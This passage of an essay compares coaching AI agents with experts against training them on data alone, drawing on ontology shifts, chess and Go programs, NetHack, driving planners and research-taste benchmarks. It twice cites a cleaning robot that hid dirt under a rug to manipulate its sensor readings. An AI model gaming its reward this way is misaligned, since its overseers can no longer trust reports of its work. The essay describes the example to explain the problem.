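A goal in the middle of the corridor would be harder to translate. Suppose the programmer had chosen the third of the four positions because it had a charging socket. The same translation would give full value to the fourth of the five positions and half value to the middle one, although the socket could be at either, because the program compares the structure of the two models and that structure contains nothing about sockets. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

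Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reading only stands in for the result that people care about, and an agent may manipulate it. Osei's cleaning robot manipulated its readings by hiding dirt under a rug.

The second premise fits some agents better than others. A language model with fixed weights doesn't replace its ontology while it works. But a company may keep an instruction file for years and change the model that reads it several times, and each new model may have a different ontology from the last.

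John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar mismatch between a person's model and a machine's, which can arise even if neither model changes. It starts by observing that people care about things like trees and other people's happiness rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They infer these things using their own model of the world, and they want them to actually go well, so a false belief that all is well wouldn't satisfy them. But something in a person's model may have no counterpart in the machine's model, or in reality.

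Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A machine that adopts this person's model of the world will make plans for ghosts, and its predictions will be wrong. If it uses a more accurate model, that model will contain no ghosts to make happy. Wentworth concludes that before a machine can learn what people value, somebody has to define what it means for part of one model to correspond to something in the world or in another model.

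A reader commented that people already have ways of coping when something they valued turns out not to exist. The reader argued that the machine should learn which of these people endorse, rather than rely on a general formula for matching models. This seems right for ghosts, but the machine would have to learn how people cope through the same kind of imperfect model.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, calls it "model splintering" when a rule that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a richer one. Armstrong notes that people define rules using the features of an imperfect model. In the cases they know, several features always occur together, so it makes no difference which of them the rule mentions. When a new case has some of those features but not others, two or more natural versions of the rule can fit all the old cases but conflict in the new one. For example, a machine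 may learn to sort red cubes from blue eggs. A rule based on colour would then put a red egg with the cubes, while a rule based on shape would put it with the eggs.

A reasoning shortcut means the machine has learned something other than the correct meaning, but with the red egg, even the person who taught the machine may not know the answer. Armstrong therefore separates cases where the machine needs more feedback from cases where people's own preferences are unsettled, which more feedback won't resolve. In an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places small changes, such as going somewhere new, on a continuum with a complete change of ontology. The consultant's screen would then be a milder form of the same problem as the robot's strange map. The proposed response is for the machine to notice when its rule has more than one natural extension, and then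 to ask or act cautiously. This works only if the machine's model includes the feature that has changed.

### Do machines arrive at human concepts by themselves?

One reply to these arguments is that capable learners will form many of the same concepts as people, because those concepts are useful for prediction. *The Pointers Problem* itself makes this point about trees. Even an alien could notice that a certain pattern occurs all over the Earth and that it can learn something about other trees by examining one.

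Chess provides some evidence. The program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that the values of many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the numbers inside its network.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a less encouraging result for a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested whether simple formulas could detect six concepts, such as control of the centre, from the numbers in each of its layers. Accuracy reached 85 per cent in the early layers but was typically 50 to 65 per cent in the deep ones, which are closer to the choice of move. They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places.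 The most accurate type of formula, fitted to ordinary chess, did 4 to 11 percentage points worse on these positions.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network plays well by moving away from human concepts. But the deep layers may still contain those concepts in a form that these formulas can't detect. Even when a formula does detect a concept, the network can contain that information without using it. Chess is also a favourable case for convergence because people and programs share the same board and exact rules, while concepts like "congested" or "harm" have no exact rules.

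The other reply, a good answer to many of the older difficulties, is that language models have already learned ordinary meanings from text. In three quarters of Zhang and colleagues' random scenarios, all five OpenAI models complied with the specification even though the values in them conflicted. But ordinary meaning doesn't settle the cases that interested Waismann and Hart, where even a fluent speaker has to make a choice. It also doesn't cover local usage, such as the label "B8" for a group of airlines. And having the right concept isn't enough if the agent's behaviour depends on something else.

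### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A machine may also have useful concepts that the expert lacks. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the network's activations that distinguished the best line from the others.

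Most patterns found in this way are little use to people, so the researchers applied two filters. They checked whether a pattern was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then testing whether this version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also checked whether the pattern was new by testing whether it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players.

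Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
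| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved. The percentages fit a test of 12 positions for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth may have found only one more move than before. All four received the teaching, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the study suggests that people can learn from a machine's concepts through examples, without a verbal definition.

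Before the lessons, these grandmasters rejected AlphaZero's move in most of the positions. If one of them had coached the program and corrected each move that looked wrong, many of the corrections would have made it play worse. A chess coach can check whether a correction helps by playing the game out, but a doctor or a porter coaching an agent often can't run a similar test.

### Learning when to ask

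If nobody can foresee every case, the agent could hand over to an expert when it meets an unfamiliar one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this. A "novice" agent masters one set of tasks by itself, then faces a different set with an expert available. At each step, a separate policy decides which of them acts. This policy has to be learned without access to the expert or the new tasks, much as a robot might leave the factory before anyone knows which hospital it will work in.

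Expert help costs points. Whenever the expert acts, the score for that step is:

*r* = *R* − α*R̄*

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *R̄* is the average reward the expert earns per step, and α sets the penalty for asking for help. If α is 1, an agent that always defers to the expert scores about zero. If α is 0, there is no penalty, so the agent may as well always defer. The researchers tested each policy at several values of α and combined the results.

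The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, made up of grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. Some methods have the novice ask for help when its preferred action has a low probability or is barely more probable than the next one. Others have it ask when the situation looks unlike the training data. The simplest has it ask at random, with a probability chosen in advance. To choose settings without the real expert, the researchers used the trained novice as the expert and a less trained copy as the novice.

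No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 of the 19 environments, methods based on the novice's confidence did significantly better than the one that detects unfamiliar situations. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy directly on the new tasks with the expert present, which a real developer couldn't do in advance. This policy did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments, so asking at the right moments could have improved results a lot.

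The policies trained with the expert present also did better in 15 environments with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that an agent trained only to work alone acquires little usable information about when it needs help. The experts in the benchmark were programs that always responded, and each request carried a fixed penalty. But a porter may be busy, get annoyed by the tenth question or give the wrong answer.

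*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested a robot both in simulation and with real operators. As it explored an area, the robot used its own progress and the results of earlier interventions to learn when to alert its operator. In both settings, it explored better with fewer alerts and less work for the operator.

Lack of progress is a useful signal that a robot is stuck, but misunderstanding a word may not slow the robot down. If the robot classifies the consultant's screen as furniture, it will drive round the screen and deliver the sample on time. Because its confidence will be high and its progress good, neither signal will prompt it to ask the porter whether it should have given way.

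## Coached agents compared with agents that learn from data alone

Coaching takes an expert's time, and a developer could often spend the same money on more practice or examples for the agent. Many of the experiments that seem to show which is better gave one side an advantage unrelated to coaching.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose a hospital buys two identical robots. The head porter coaches one for a week, and the other learns only by practising. Even if the coached robot does better after a month, the coaching may have been a poor investment, because the same money might have bought the other robot ten times as much practice. A fair comparison gives both robots the same data and computing power, and counts the human hours spent on each, including time spent labelling examples and designing rewards.

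The test should also include unfamiliar cases, such as a different hospital. The porter's rules may fit only one building, and the other robot may have memorised that building's corridors.

The software that runs an agent also affects its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. If a coached agent were tested with the software that preserves reasoning and an uncoached one with the standard software, the coached agent would score higher even if the coaching was useless.

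The result can also depend on when the agents are compared. In this invented example, the coached robot starts well, but one of the porter's rules permanently stops it from using a corridor that is usually fine.

| Deliveries so far | Coached robot: samples on time | Uncoached robot: samples on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 85% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 83% |
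| 20,000 | 85% | 93% |

If both robots improve smoothly, the uncoached one overtakes the coached one after about 10,700 deliveries. Because of its early deficit, it needs about 40,000 deliveries to catch up in total samples delivered on time, which takes more than two years at 50 deliveries a day. A hospital that needs its samples on time this year would therefore choose the porter's coaching, although a researcher who wants the best possible robot would choose practice.

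If the porter's advice only gives the robot a starting point for learning, as in Maclin and Shavlik's network, practice can remove the bad rule. The coached robot may then stay ahead of the uncoached one or end up level with it.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the curves do cross in the end. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases this on four observations about the history of AI:

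1. People who design agents keep supplying them with their own knowledge of the task.
2. At first the agent improves every time, which pleases its designers.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which uses search and learning to take advantage of more computing power.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Within a single research project, the available computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like one of the only ways to improve. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available. Sutton accepts that a program could in principle use both human knowledge and more computing power, but working on one takes time away from the other, and programs full of human knowledge tend to be complicated in ways that make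 them harder to scale up.

The first observation is hard to dispute. The second is too strong, since advice against passing along the edges of the field did not consistently help Kuhlmann and colleagues' soccer players. The Hearts program fits the third, because all its learners stopped improving at about the same level, apparently limited by what the advice left out.

For the fourth, Sutton gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants who used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to entrants who used statistical methods and much more computation. Deep learning later replaced those methods, using even less human knowledge and more data. The chess example is less clear. Sutton attributes Kasparov's defeat to massive search, but Deep Blue also had about 8,000 hand-chosen features.

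Even if all four observations are right, they don't establish how long the long run is. Sutton notes that Go took 20 years longer than chess. A laboratory that needs thyroid reports interpreted this year can't wait that long, but it could use rules now and replace them when something better arrives.

### Where the human work goes

Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successful learning systems had moved human ingenuity somewhere else rather than removing it. Networks that label photographs use convolution, a human design that lets them recognise an object anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would be many times more expensive to train. People also choose the rest of the network's architecture and how it trains, and they put knowledge into the labels on the training pictures.

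As an example of missing knowledge, Brooks describes a network trained for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People can tell the two apart by colour, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no reliable way to infer an object's real colour from pixel colours, which change with the light. Engineers could fix this by building in a stage that corrects for lighting or by collecting many more labelled pictures, and Brooks counts both as adding human knowledge.

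People also set the goal by deciding what earns a reward. The cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug shows how much can depend on that decision.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, and he advises building in methods for discovering things rather than the discoveries. Convolution is arguably such a method, since it builds in the assumption that an object's position doesn't change what it is, but no knowledge of particular objects such as stop signs. A commenter on Brooks's post thought the trick was to build in knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and added that it wasn't at all obvious how. Whoever wrote TLPlan's rules had to solve the same problem.

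Brooks also wanted comparisons to include the total cost of each solution. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and training large networks was already too expensive for most university departments. These are good reasons for a small organisation to prefer an expert's rules, but they don't show that a company with enough money would get a worse agent by training it on data.

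### Go without human games

The best-known evidence for Sutton's view came from DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from games between strong human players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

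That version also had an older design, so the match doesn't show what the human games contributed. Two other comparisons give better evidence of this. In one, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves in human games. It played better than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting strong players' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

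The other comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning and search methods as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and received some hand-designed inputs describing the position. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against it. This is strong evidence that Go programs don't need human games, though it doesn't separate the effect of the games from the effect of the hand-designed inputs.

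People supplied AlphaGo Zero with a good deal, even though it was described as learning "without human knowledge." It had the exact rules of Go, which it used to work out the result of every move it considered and to score finished games. Its network was designed for a grid. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the position, which gave it eight training examples for every one it played. And it needed an enormous amount of practice. The larger version played 29 million games, which would take a person 29,000 years at 1,000 games a year.

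DeepMind later removed some of this built-in knowledge. AlphaZero didn't use the board's symmetry, and it learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go, training separately for each game. In a 1,000-game chess match reported in 2018, it won 155 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's practice games, so the match didn't compare programs developed with equal computing power. A successor, MuZero, learned its own model of what each move would lead to and played about as well. It was still given the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game.

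### How Stockfish changed teachers

When Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain, lost to AlphaZero, it scored positions with a function that people had written and tuned over many years, in the style of GNU Chess. In September 2020, version 12 added a small neural network to score positions, using a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. According to the developers, version 12 won ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost. In a pair, each program plays the same opening once with White and once with Black. The hand-written function remained as a backup for some positions until version 16.1 removed it in February 2024.

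The first network learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's search had produced using the hand-written evaluation. Those scores were better than the evaluation alone because the search looked several moves ahead. The network therefore learned indirectly from the human rules it replaced. Later networks also learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, which, like AlphaZero, was trained through self-play.

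People still write the rest of Stockfish, including the rules for which moves to search more deeply. Volunteers propose changes, and the project keeps those that do well in thousands of test games, so people no longer have to trust their own judgement about whether a change helps. In chess, learning has replaced the expert's weighing of many small factors, which experts find hard to put into numbers.

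### NetHack

Agents that learn from data alone did much worse in NetHack, a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects an amulet and escapes with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time, a long game takes tens of thousands of moves, and death is permanent. Success also depends on many odd facts. For example, a character near death can usually recover by praying, but praying again too soon angers the god. A player can write this rule down in one line, while an agent that learns by trial and error would have to discover it from rare events about a thousand turns apart.

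A NetHack competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 allowed any kind of program. The winner, AutoAscend, consisted of hand-written strategies for fighting, exploring, eating and so on. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus report in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) that the median score of the hand-written programs was more than four times that of the neural ones. No program came close to finishing the game.

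Learning agents have improved since, largely by imitating the winner, AutoAscend. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games, including which strategy it was using at each moment, and trained neural networks on them. Their best agent beat earlier neural agents by 25 per cent when it could also practise in the game, but larger networks and more data weren't enough to close the gap with AutoAscend. In 2024, Wołczyk and colleagues raised the best neural score for one type of character from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points. Their agent had first learned from AutoAscend's games, and it improved because they kept it from forgetting what it had learned as it practised further.

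So the best learners were taught by an expert's program, much like the first Stockfish network, but unlike that network they hadn't clearly overtaken their teacher. BALROG (2024), an early test of language models, found that the best one got about 1.5 per cent of the way through NetHack on average, even though such models can describe the rules quite well.

None of these results covers the language models of late 2026, which are much better at unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to keep track of the game. Written rules may therefore be a good way to play such games whether or not a human expert writes them. But ARC-AGI-3 is less demanding than NetHack in one respect, because its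 games are short enough for a person to work out in a single sitting.

### Planning a car's path

In 2023, a competition called nuPlan tested programs that decide where a self-driving car should go over the next few seconds. The simulated situations came from recordings of real traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues won with a surprisingly simple program, described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Its main part works as follows:

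1. It finds the centre line of the lane that leads along the route.
2. It considers 15 options, made up of five target speeds and three positions relative to the centre line. A standard formula keeps a safe distance from the car in front.
3. It simulates each option a few seconds ahead and scores it for collisions, progress, comfort and so on.
4. It follows the option with the highest score.

The table shows scores out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenarios. In one version of the test, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and in the second, they react to the program's car.

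| Planner | How it works | Other cars replay | Other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 winner's main part | Rules | 93 | 92 |
| The distance-keeping formula alone | Rules | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 59 | 55 |
| CaRL (2025) | Learned | 91 | 91 |

The winning entry also used a learned part, but only to predict the later section of the car's path, because the competition also scored entries on how well they forecast what the human driver had done. Dauner and colleagues found that forecasting a driver is a different skill from driving. A network that was very good at forecasting scored only 50 to 54 when it had to drive. The Go network trained on human games had a similar problem.

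The comparison wasn't neutral, because the program chose its path using criteria much like those in the competition's scoring. Its programmers knew what would be scored, just as TLPlan's team did when they told their planner to collect satellite data. But learned planners can be given that information too, as a reward.

Learned planners have since almost caught up. In 2024 PLUTO was reported as the first learned planner to beat the 2023 rules, although its best result used an extra step that simulated the network's suggestions and scored them by rules. CaRL, by Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, came close without such a step. It practised on 500 million samples with a reward based mainly on how much of the route it completed. More elaborate rewards, with separate terms for factors such as position and direction, had worked worse when the researchers used more data in each training step. This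 supports Sutton's third observation, since the detailed guidance hindered learning as training grew.

The high scores are also weak evidence of how well the planners handle unusual situations. Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) altered nuPlan scenarios to add problems such as an accident blocking the lane. Neither the rules nor the learned planners could drive safely through them. The 2023 rules allowed only three positions relative to the centre line, which isn't enough to get around a crash.

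### An expert's outline with learned numbers

As Dawes's formulas suggested, experts often know what matters in a task and in which direction, but can't supply exact numbers. In *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University (Zhu, 2026), the expert describes a strategy in English and demonstrates the task. A language model turns the description into a small program with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers to match the demonstrations.

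For a racing game, the expert might say "slow down when there is a corner ahead". The program then contains a quantity for how sharply the track bends, another for the target speed, and a connection that lowers the target speed as the bend gets sharper. The demonstrations determine how much the target speed falls. The language model also has to choose sensible starting values, which should at least reflect whether each factor raises or lowers the result. In another task, landing a simulated spacecraft, using random starting values reduced the average success rate from 89 to 70 per cent.

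Zhu compared these programs with ordinary neural networks trained on the same demonstrations. In the landing task, a program with 15 adjustable numbers succeeded at least 20 per cent more often than a network of similar size, and at least 7 per cent more often than one 25 times larger. In the racing game, the program did well after only two demonstrated laps and continued to outperform a network 200 times its size as the number of laps grew. When Zhu added random errors to the steering and pedals, the program kept about 65 per cent of its score at a noise level that made the network perform much worse.

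One cause was a sentence in the expert's description about steering less at high speed. The car had rear-wheel drive and spun easily. The expert never lost control, so the demonstrations conveyed this knowledge only implicitly, and the network sometimes steered too hard and spun off the track.

The landing test was especially favourable to the method. The demonstrations came from a hand-written program, and the "expert knowledge" was a description of how that program worked. A human expert's explanation would probably match the expert's behaviour less well.

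Zhu therefore also tested the approach with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half taught a racing agent through demonstrations alone. The other half could also give instructions, look at a summary of the agent's strategy, and revise their instructions, which were short, at about 55 tokens (word fragments) per person.

| | Demonstrations only | With instructions |
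|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the practice track | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| Amount of demonstration used | 9,699 | 5,455 |
| Minutes taken | 28.5 | 35.9 |

The agents drove about equally well on the track they had practised on, but the group with instructions used 44 per cent less demonstration. Its agents were also faster by about 8 points on unfamiliar tracks and by about 11 when Zhu added noise.

However, the saving in human time is doubtful. Zhu calls the amounts in the second row "demonstrations", but they make sense only as steps of the simulation, which runs at 25 steps a second. On that reading, instructions saved each person less than three minutes of driving, but the whole session took seven minutes longer on average. The difference in session length wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people finished sooner. The instructions did produce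 an agent that coped better with new conditions, an advantage that a test on the practice track alone would not have shown.

Zhu tested whether the language model could have supplied the useful knowledge about driving by itself. When it wrote a program without anyone's instructions, the resulting agents did significantly worse. The method can't help with skills people can't describe, such as moving politely through a crowd. Another limitation is that the agent treats whatever speed it sees in the demonstrations as what the teacher meant by "fast".

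### Explanations for an expert who gives none

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, start from the opposite situation, in which an expert shows what to do and never says why. Their experts are mostly programs that compute near-perfect poker strategies. A language model learns from them in several rounds:

1. The model sees a situation and a rough summary of what the expert does there, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight possible explanations.
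2. For each explanation, the program checks whether reading it makes the model more likely to choose the expert's action.
3. It keeps up to two explanations, provided they help.
4. The model trains on the situation, the chosen explanations and the expert's exact strategy. The next round starts with the improved model.

The score in the second step is:

Δ = log P(expert's action | situation, explanation) − log P(expert's action | situation)

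Suppose the expert folds, and without any explanation the model would fold with probability 0.3. If an explanation about weak cards raises this to 0.6, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69, and the program can keep the explanation. An explanation that sounds just as convincing but lowers the probability to 0.25 has a negative Δ, so the program discards it.

The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the same model, Qwen3-8B. In one, the model learned to copy the expert's actions without any reasoning. In the other, called expert iteration, the model reasoned before choosing an action, and was trained on the attempts that came closest to the expert's action. The table shows results on cases that weren't in the training data. For poker, the numbers measure how far the model's probabilities were from the expert's, where 0 means identical. For stacking blocks with a simulated robot, they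 show the share of blocks in the right place.

| Training | Small poker game, new card ranks | Large poker game, new situations | Stacking blocks, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 40% |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 44% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 58% |

LeAct did best in all three. LeAct and expert iteration both started from a model that had trained on a stronger language model's examples and already placed 48 per cent of the blocks correctly. Expert iteration made the model worse at the new tasks, and copying actions, a separate single round of training, also ended below 48 per cent. LeAct's advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues kept explanations at random instead of by Δ. LeAct used about as much computing as expert iteration.

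The expert, a poker solver, reaches its strategy through repeated calculation and has no reasons in words, so the explanations come from LeAct, which finds reasoning that leads this particular model to the same actions. Compton and Jansen thought that human experts' justifications also didn't describe how they had reached their conclusions, but ripple-down rules still worked.

The team didn't test any human experts, so it is less clear whether the method would work with one. One of the poker games had 47,040 distinct situations, and the solver supplied a strategy for every one. In the block-stacking tasks, the expert was a collection of successful attempts by stronger language models, which is closer to what a person could provide.

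### Does it depend on whether a computer can check the answer?

DeLong (2025) accepts the bitter lesson in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, an introduction to Sutton's essay, and asks where it stops applying. One possible answer is that learning works better than expert knowledge wherever a computer can check the result. The program can then practise as much as its owners can afford, and nobody has to know how to solve the problem. If only people can judge the result, experts are still needed.

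Results in mathematics and physics fit this view well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems with checkable answers. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof made via Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that might each take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of them without hints, for under three dollars each.

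These models' training text includes centuries of mathematics, so they didn't learn from data alone as AlphaGo Zero did. But nobody had to supply rules or concepts for the particular problem.

Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had a language model write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

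Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, managed 60 per cent, and the rest were close to chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

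Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they could read the researchers' instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points.

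Coaching the models with examples of the researchers' earlier judgements helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, much as GPT-6-Luna learned lists of airlines and missed the rule behind them.

It is also uncertain how much there was to learn. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. Discussion and keeping only confident judgements raised this to 68 per cent, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, explains that human judgement has to be the standard because there is nothing else to compare with. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement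 estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web.

A different test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), suggests that models can have good research judgement when they see results. It gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate program ran it, and the model used the result to design the next one. *TasteVal* measured efficiency by how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

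TasteVal also shows that the leading models' rate of progress depends heavily on the measure used. Their results have doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency, but only about every 15 months when measured by final score, with no recent acceleration.

TASTE and TasteVal differ in more than whether a computer can check the answer, because in TasteVal the problem was already chosen and the model could learn from its mistakes as it went along. But a study by Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner supports the same conclusion. In their study, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, that existing tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In AI safety, then, models have done better than researchers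 at improving a measured score but worse at predicting which proposals other researchers would value.

The same difficulty seems to arise in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. A manager or a porter can explain to the model what they want, which is information a checking program usually can't provide.

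But checkability can't be the whole explanation. NetHack and nuPlan both produce exact scores, and expert-written programs won both competitions. SkillsBench also used programs to check every task, and written procedures still raised success rates. An exact score helps a coach as well as a learner, because the coach can see at once whether a correction worked. Stockfish's volunteers improve its search this way.

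Learning from data alone also depends on how quickly an agent can make attempts. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because a game of Go needs only a computer. Checking whether a blood sample arrived on time is as easy as checking who won a game, but at 50 deliveries a day, the hospital robot would need almost 1,600 years to make 29 million attempts. It could practise in a simulator instead, but somebody who knew the hospital would have to tell the programmers to include the lunch trolleys.
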